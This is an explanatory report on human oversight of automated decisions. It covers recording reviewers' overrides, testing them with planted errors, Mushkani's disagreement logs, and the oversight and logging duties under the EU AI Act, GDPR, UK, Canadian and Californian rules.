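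Preparing people's judgements for training a model can remove much of the disagreement in them. In a Montréal experiment described in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), residents compared pairs of AI-generated pictures of public spaces on criteria such as safety and comfort, and could answer that neither picture was better. The training method needed one winner for each pair, so the researchers left out the neutral answers and reduced three judgements on each pair to one by majority vote.

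Residents then compared pictures from the retrained model with pictures from the original. They preferred the new model's pictures 700 times and the original's 300 times, and chose neither 1,100 times. The new model won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which residents picked a winner, but only a third of the total. Reporting only the first figure would make residents seem to agree far more than they did.

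A safer approach is to do a blind recheck of overrides and of a random sample of accepted recommendations, and to train only on the results. The office should also keep each reviewer's original decision, because the influence method requires a record of who decided what, and later staff may want to know which questions their predecessors disagreed on.

### Planting known errors

None of these methods measures how many errors reviewers miss, because staff don't log what they fail to notice. Airports measure misses by testing their security screeners during ordinary work. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. The software reveals the test if the screener flags the image, and reports a miss if they clear the bag. The airport can then count how many of these images each screener catches.

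A benefits office could do the same with recommendations it knows to be wrong. The arithmetic shows how many it would need. If a reviewer misses a share m of planted errors, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing about 15 per cent of errors, at the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence range. To bring that limit down to 5 per cent, the reviewer has to catch 60 out of 60. If the reviewer misses one, the limit rises to nearly 8 per cent.

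A caseworker who handles 200 recommendations a week, two of them planted errors, would need 30 weeks to reach 60 planted errors. Ten caseworkers could reach 60 between them in three weeks, but the result would be a group average, which could be excellent even if one person missed a lot. If each test took 17 minutes, as Ms A's case did, 60 tests would take 17 working hours.

The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, since a caseworker who spots every swapped digit may still miss misapplied rules. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which could keep reviewers more alert. If 1 per cent of real recommendations are wrong and the office plants another 1 per cent, its staff see about twice as many errors as usual.

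### Keeping tests away from real people

An airport passenger whose bag is used to test screeners with a false weapon loses a minute or two. In a benefits office, if a caseworker accepts a planted recommendation to refuse a claim, the claimant could be left without rent money. The office could have the software hold the decision until a supervisor cancels the test, but software can fail, and even a short delay could harm a claimant facing eviction.

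Closed or invented cases are the safest test material. Warren and colleagues tested readers on past X-rays, so no decision could affect a patient's care. An office can put altered copies of old files into the queue, with new names and no connection to the payment system. The copies need careful preparation, because staff may recognise them if the dates look wrong or the claimant never telephones.

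If an office tests reviewers on live cases, it should plant only errors that are harmless when missed. It should never remove a genuine warning, because a reviewer who overlooks the danger would then have no second chance to see it. A hospital, for example, should not hide a real allergy to find out whether its doctors check for one. Where a mistake could kill someone or send them to jail, the office should test only on closed cases.

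Reviewers should know that the office plants errors to test them, though not when, and should learn the result of each test soon afterwards. If managers punish single misses, staff may start overriding anything that looks like a test. Someone who sees an alarming file may also assume it is a test and treat it less urgently, so staff should handle every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

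Finally, the office has to label the tests in its records once they are over. Otherwise, if staff rejected 60 test refusals with the same planted fault, those rejections would look like a real cluster, and an engineer could spend a week searching for the cause. Any test refusals that staff accepted could end up in the training data as correct answers.

### Disagreements that have no right answer

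All four uses assume that somebody could eventually find out who was right. There is a fact about whether Ms A's deposits came from her savings. But two caseworkers could agree on every fact about a claim and still disagree about how strong the evidence of undeclared income should be before the council refuses to help with rent. More data can't settle that disagreement, though a tiebreaker can decide an individual case.

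City planning has many disputes of this kind. Some cities use machine learning to score photographs of streets for qualities such as safety or accessibility, and planners may use the scores to decide which streets to improve. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani proposes that cities keep a *disagreement log* of conflicts about what such scores should measure. Each entry would contain:

- the date of the meeting and a general description of who took part
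- the question in dispute, with at least two positions if people held them
- the evidence that participants cited
- what they still disagreed about at the end, and why
- any decision, such as changing a criterion, restricting the system's use, collecting more evidence or pausing the system
- who has to act on the decision, and by when

Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), defines a log that preserves remaining disagreement as legitimate evidence, though a statistician might treat that disagreement as measurement error. An entry can stay open for years and limit what the city may do with the system in the meantime, whereas a case in a dissent log closes once someone has decided it.

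A second document, the *value register*, would be public. It would sort the criteria into those people agree on enough to set a standard, those they still dispute, and those that photographs can't show. For a disputed criterion, the city would have to publish separate scores for different groups of residents instead of averaging them.

Mushkani's work with residents of Montréal gives some support to the idea that an average can conceal differences between groups. Twelve people rated photographs of 20 streets, first alone and then after discussion in small groups. Discussion brought their ratings closer together, but they still disagreed more about how inclusive a street was than about how attractive it was. Older men, young women and people with impaired mobility tended to give lower scores for inclusivity, though these group differences are tentative with so few participants.

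*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* describes a hypothetical planning department that wants to use street scores to choose where to improve access along a main road. A standing panel that includes residents first decides which criteria are in dispute. The department then publishes its map with the disagreement log and the version of the register it used. If complaints later cluster in a neighbourhood with few photographs, the panel can recommend that the city pause the system or go back to an earlier version.

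The panel can only recommend, so a city that likes its map could record every objection and proceed regardless. Mushkani acknowledges that officials could follow the procedure without responding to what people say, and leaves open whether cities would use the power to pause. A public log would at least let residents see that the city had heard an objection and gone ahead anyway. The log might be hard to maintain, because somebody has to organise the meetings, pay participants and write down people's positions in words they would accept.

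A benefits office could adopt part of this at little cost. When caseworkers' written reasons show that they accept the facts but object to the rule or threshold, staff could move those entries to a public list, with claimants' details removed. Elected councillors could then decide whether a 0.70 probability of undeclared income is enough to refuse someone help, and publish the arguments they rejected.

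## Legal duties to allow and record overrides

An office can learn from its reviewers' disagreements only if it records them, and few laws clearly require this. Laws on automated decisions can impose three separate duties: to make an override possible, to make the review meaningful, and to record what the reviewer decided. In Ms A's case, a button that changes a refusal to a payment would make an override possible. For the review to be meaningful, the caseworker would also need her bank statements, time to read them and the authority to pay. The council could meet both of these duties without keeping the note about the three transfers.

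### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to public benefits. It divides these duties between *providers*, which develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, which use it. If Ms A lived in an EU country, her council would be a deployer.

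Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much oversight a given system needs.

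Deployers are largely responsible for making the review meaningful. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case. An official with 3,000 cases a day could still have the necessary competence, training and authority, so a claimant would have to argue that "support" includes enough time to read the file.

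Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles and what happens to staff who override recommendations. An inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning much more easily than whether an overseer is aware of the bias.

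The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If one of two officers rejects the match, the deployer can't act unless a third confirms it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

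None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Articles 12, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as deciding on benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Legislators explained that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

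### What the Act's logs would capture

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not mention overrides, reviewers' decisions or reasons.

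Article 12 of the EU AI Act mentions reviewers only where it sets the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. If two officers confirmed a match and a third rejected it, the minimum entries would identify all three but would not show who objected or why.

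For other systems, the log should arguably capture overrides, since repeated overrides can help identify risks. If the caseworker clicks "reject" inside the AI system, the software can log the click. But many offices show the score in one program and record the decision in another, so the AI system may register nothing. Software also can't generate the caseworker's reason automatically. Article 12 might therefore produce a list of overrides in some offices, but its text does not require a log of disagreement, and disagreement that didn't change the outcome would probably go unrecorded.

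Researchers disagree about how much the article requires in practice. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding compliance gaps, treats six fields as mandatory (the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags), but not the operator's decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of this kind are insufficient where people and AI decide together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when a person reviewed the work, and who owned the final decision. This would bring Article 12 much closer to requiring records of joint decisions. However, the paper offers one interpretation, which it illustrates with an invented hiring process and a Canadian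 dispute involving an airline.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads Article 12 more cautiously, accepting that a bare log may satisfy part of it. The paper argues that Article 14 is a stronger basis for fuller records, because a deployer can't use a log to prove that oversight of a decision was possible if the log lacks the facts needed to judge that. This argument seems better because it gives an organisation that expects to be challenged a reason to record more, without adding to the wording of Article 12. But even a good record would only be evidence of oversight, and keeping it would not fulfil the duty to oversee.

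Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. This duty does not cover notes that a caseworker writes in a separate case file. A council that keeps its logs for only six months might delete them before an appeal is heard, although the claimant could argue that decisions open to appeal require a longer period.

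The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide for smaller companies, that many teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that companies be able to show who the reviewer was, what they could decide, what should have made them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This advice is sensible but more specific than the Act.

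### A right to an explanation

People affected by a decision may be able to make the deployer disclose some of this information. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer, under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no other EU law already gives the same right.

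If Ms A's caseworker had accepted the refusal, the council would have had to explain what part the model played. To do so accurately, it would have needed a record of what the caseworker saw and whether the score changed their mind. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That standard would be hard to meet with only a system log.

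It is uncertain when people can start to use Article 86. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027.

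### Unfinished standards

Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open. Under the Act, a system that follows a *harmonised standard* (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the requirement that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

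Two of the unfinished standards concern logs. One is a European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. The other, ISO/IEC 24970, is international, and Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes its subject as logging events in AI systems and lists June 2027 as the publication date. That description suggests the standard will cover system events more than reviewers' reasons, though it could still include overrides as events.

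A third draft, the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight itself and was open for comment until 7 October 2026. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore give more guidance on designing an override button than on how a benefits office should treat the person who uses it.

### Token involvement and the Uber judgment

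Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, but that person can still demand human intervention. The restriction doesn't apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision from the start.

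Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that somebody reviewed each case. The Dutch regulator's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025) quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must be able to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. Article 22 doesn't require organisations to log overrides, but the GDPR requires them to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

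In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic when it deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, while Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021. In a related judgment on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court also found that drivers were subject to automated decisions and were entitled to more information about them.

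The court did not order either company to keep a dissent log, but a co-decision record of each deactivation would have been the obvious evidence for Uber to produce. Records of cases in which the team refused to deactivate a driver would also have helped, by showing that its review could change the outcome.

### The Dutch regulator's practical tests

*Meaningful Human Intervention* is a March 2025 consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). It turns the ban on token human involvement into questions an organisation can ask about its own process. The AP stresses that the draft is not a checklist, because the answers depend on the decision.

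Many of the questions concern information. A reviewer who can't consider anything beyond the algorithm's data may have too little influence, so the decision could still count as solely automated. The AP gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm might treat the gap as suspicious, but a reviewer who can contact the person would find the explanation. In another example, a manager with the authority to override a performance alert notices that it refers to the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system.

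The AP suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the output, as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests showing reviewers deliberately wrong outputs, asking them to decide some cases without the algorithm, and tracking complaints. These measures go well beyond the text of Article 22. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

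### Britain after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

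The Act also relaxes the restriction by letting organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British organisations now have less reason to hide that software made a decision, so they may be less tempted to add a token reviewer.

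The statute does not expressly require a log of overrides. However, AI guidance that the data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote before the 2025 Act advises organisations to record whether a person asked for human intervention or contested a decision, and whether the outcome changed. It also advises them to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. Records of acceptance would therefore be as important as records of dissent, but the guides for the Home Office's IPIC tool have a gap on records of acceptance.

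### Canada and California

Before a Canadian federal department launches an automated decision system, it must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The department must state whether a person can override the system's decisions and whether there is a process to log overrides.

Answers that report safeguards earn points, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points has its raw impact score cut by 15 per cent, which can move the system to a lower level with lighter duties. A department that keeps no override log earns fewer points but can still launch the system. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision whatever the department answered.

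Departments publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can see which ones say they log overrides. But a department can truthfully answer "yes" even if its log contains only a time and a user number, with no reasons, and nobody reads it.

California's rules on automated decisions cover businesses that use personal information to make significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing or loans. The state's privacy regulator adopted the rules in 2025, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output without "human involvement".

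Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This definition is clearer than Europe's because it covers what reviewers do as well as what they are allowed to do. A reviewer who signed a batch of refusals without opening the files would fail the second condition. But the definition does not require the business to record overrides, and a regulator would need some evidence of what the reviewer had analysed.

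The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rule | Make override possible | Make review meaningful | Record overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Required in the design of high-risk systems | Reviewer needs competence, training, authority and support | Automatic logs of events; no express duty to record the decision or reasons |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Necessary if the decision is not to count as solely automated | More than a token gesture | No express duty, but the organisation needs evidence |
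| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Necessary for the same purpose | "Meaningful human involvement", with details left to guidance and regulations | No express duty; ICO guidance recommends analysing acceptances and rejections |
| Canada's assessment | Asked about; a person must decide at the two highest levels | No test of how carefully the person reviewed the case | Asks whether a logging process exists |
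| California's rules | Reviewer must have authority to change the decision | Reviewer must understand the output and analyse all relevant information | Not part of the definition |

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

A reviewer who follows the wording of these rules may still catch few errors. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, listed twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken or misleading. It presents the list as practical analysis, not legal interpretation.

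| Subject | Mistaken assumption |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected |
| | It will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People working with it | Automation does not influence human judgement |
| | A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system |
| | Reviewers have the authority to decide |
| | People and machines work better together |
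| | Reviewers have suitable means to override |
| | Transparency and explanations improve oversight |
| | Oversight can make up for the system's faults |
| The reviewers | They know what to do |
| | They are able to do it |
| | They have intentions that fit the role |

The fourth assumption matters most for Article 22, because a loose reading of "solely automated" would make that assumption law. The EDPS instead proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and build its safeguards accordingly. A very low override rate might be a reason to treat a system this way.

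The last assumption is the hardest for a rule to correct. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the authority to override the system, as most of the rules require. But their employer didn't want them to use that authority. Managers set targets for volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

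The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar problem in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that safeguard. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

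### Requiring evidence that oversight works

If competence and authority don't guarantee useful review, the law could require organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors. Green proposes this for governments before they adopt an algorithm. Laux reaches a similar position from democratic theory, in a 2023 article on what he calls *institutionalised distrust*. Democracies earn trust by planning for officials who are biased, mistaken or self-interested, with elections, courts and published accounts. Laux would plan for failings among the people who oversee AI in the same way. The EDPS summarises six principles:

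- *Justification*: organisations report why they need the system, what it is for and what they expect it to achieve.
- *Periodic mandates*: overseers such as auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation.
- *Collective decisions*: several people or bodies share the oversight, which dilutes any one person's bias.
- *Limited competence*: each overseeing body has a narrow remit.
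- *Accountability in law*: people can challenge the oversight in court.
- *Transparency*: organisations disclose how oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, whether it relies on AI, and how it performed in tests.

The duty to publish test results is the most useful of these for overrides. If Ms A's council had to report its error rates before and after review, filling a log with meaningless reasons would not help it pass. The council would also have to test its reviewers' decisions to accept recommendations. The EDPS likewise calls for regular external audits and standard measures of whether human involvement detects and corrects errors.

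Laux's other principles have drawbacks that he needs to address. Rotation could remove reviewers just as they learn a system's weaknesses. Collective decisions are also not always better. In the simulations with second reviewers, the tiebreaker often overruled a person who had correctly rejected the AI's answer. Laux accepts that institutionalised distrust would not guarantee risk-free AI and describes it as scaffolding for local arrangements. The EDPS adds that this approach may fail where an organisation's norms are biased, as the experiment with recruiters and lenders suggests.

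### Burden and surveillance

Businesses and some lawyers think the existing duties are too heavy. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She regards the July amendment as largely cosmetic because it delayed the burden without removing it. A duty to test reviewers would add to that burden.

The staff time required would depend more on the size of the sample than on the number of decisions. Rechecking 200 files at 17 minutes each takes about 57 hours, whether an office makes 2,000 decisions a year or two million. A national agency could easily spare the time, but a small council might have to take a caseworker off claims for a week and a half. Lawmakers could let small offices that use the same system pool their samples, or require the full test only where mistakes are serious. The demand on staff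 time is a better reason to adjust the duty to the organisation than to trust untested reviewers.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer with an exemption, because even a small log can expose the person who keeps it. A company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) installed software that traced each step of its AI's work, partly to comply with Article 12. The software identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. For some systems, the Act requires a record of who verified a result. To collect those names, the company would have had to change how users log in. The paper warns that collecting them could conflict with data privacy.

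The AP accepts that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It describes a pilot of the Polish profiling system in which a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". A law that required reviewers to give their name and a reason for every override, without protecting them, could discourage overrides in the same way across a whole country. Only some reviewers now have such protection, including those who oversee decisions about platform workers in the EU.

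The AP says organisations should check the quality of human review without punishing people for mistakes. A log of a named caseworker's decisions is personal data about both the caseworker and the claimant, so data protection law already provides grounds to limit who may see an individual's record and for what purpose.
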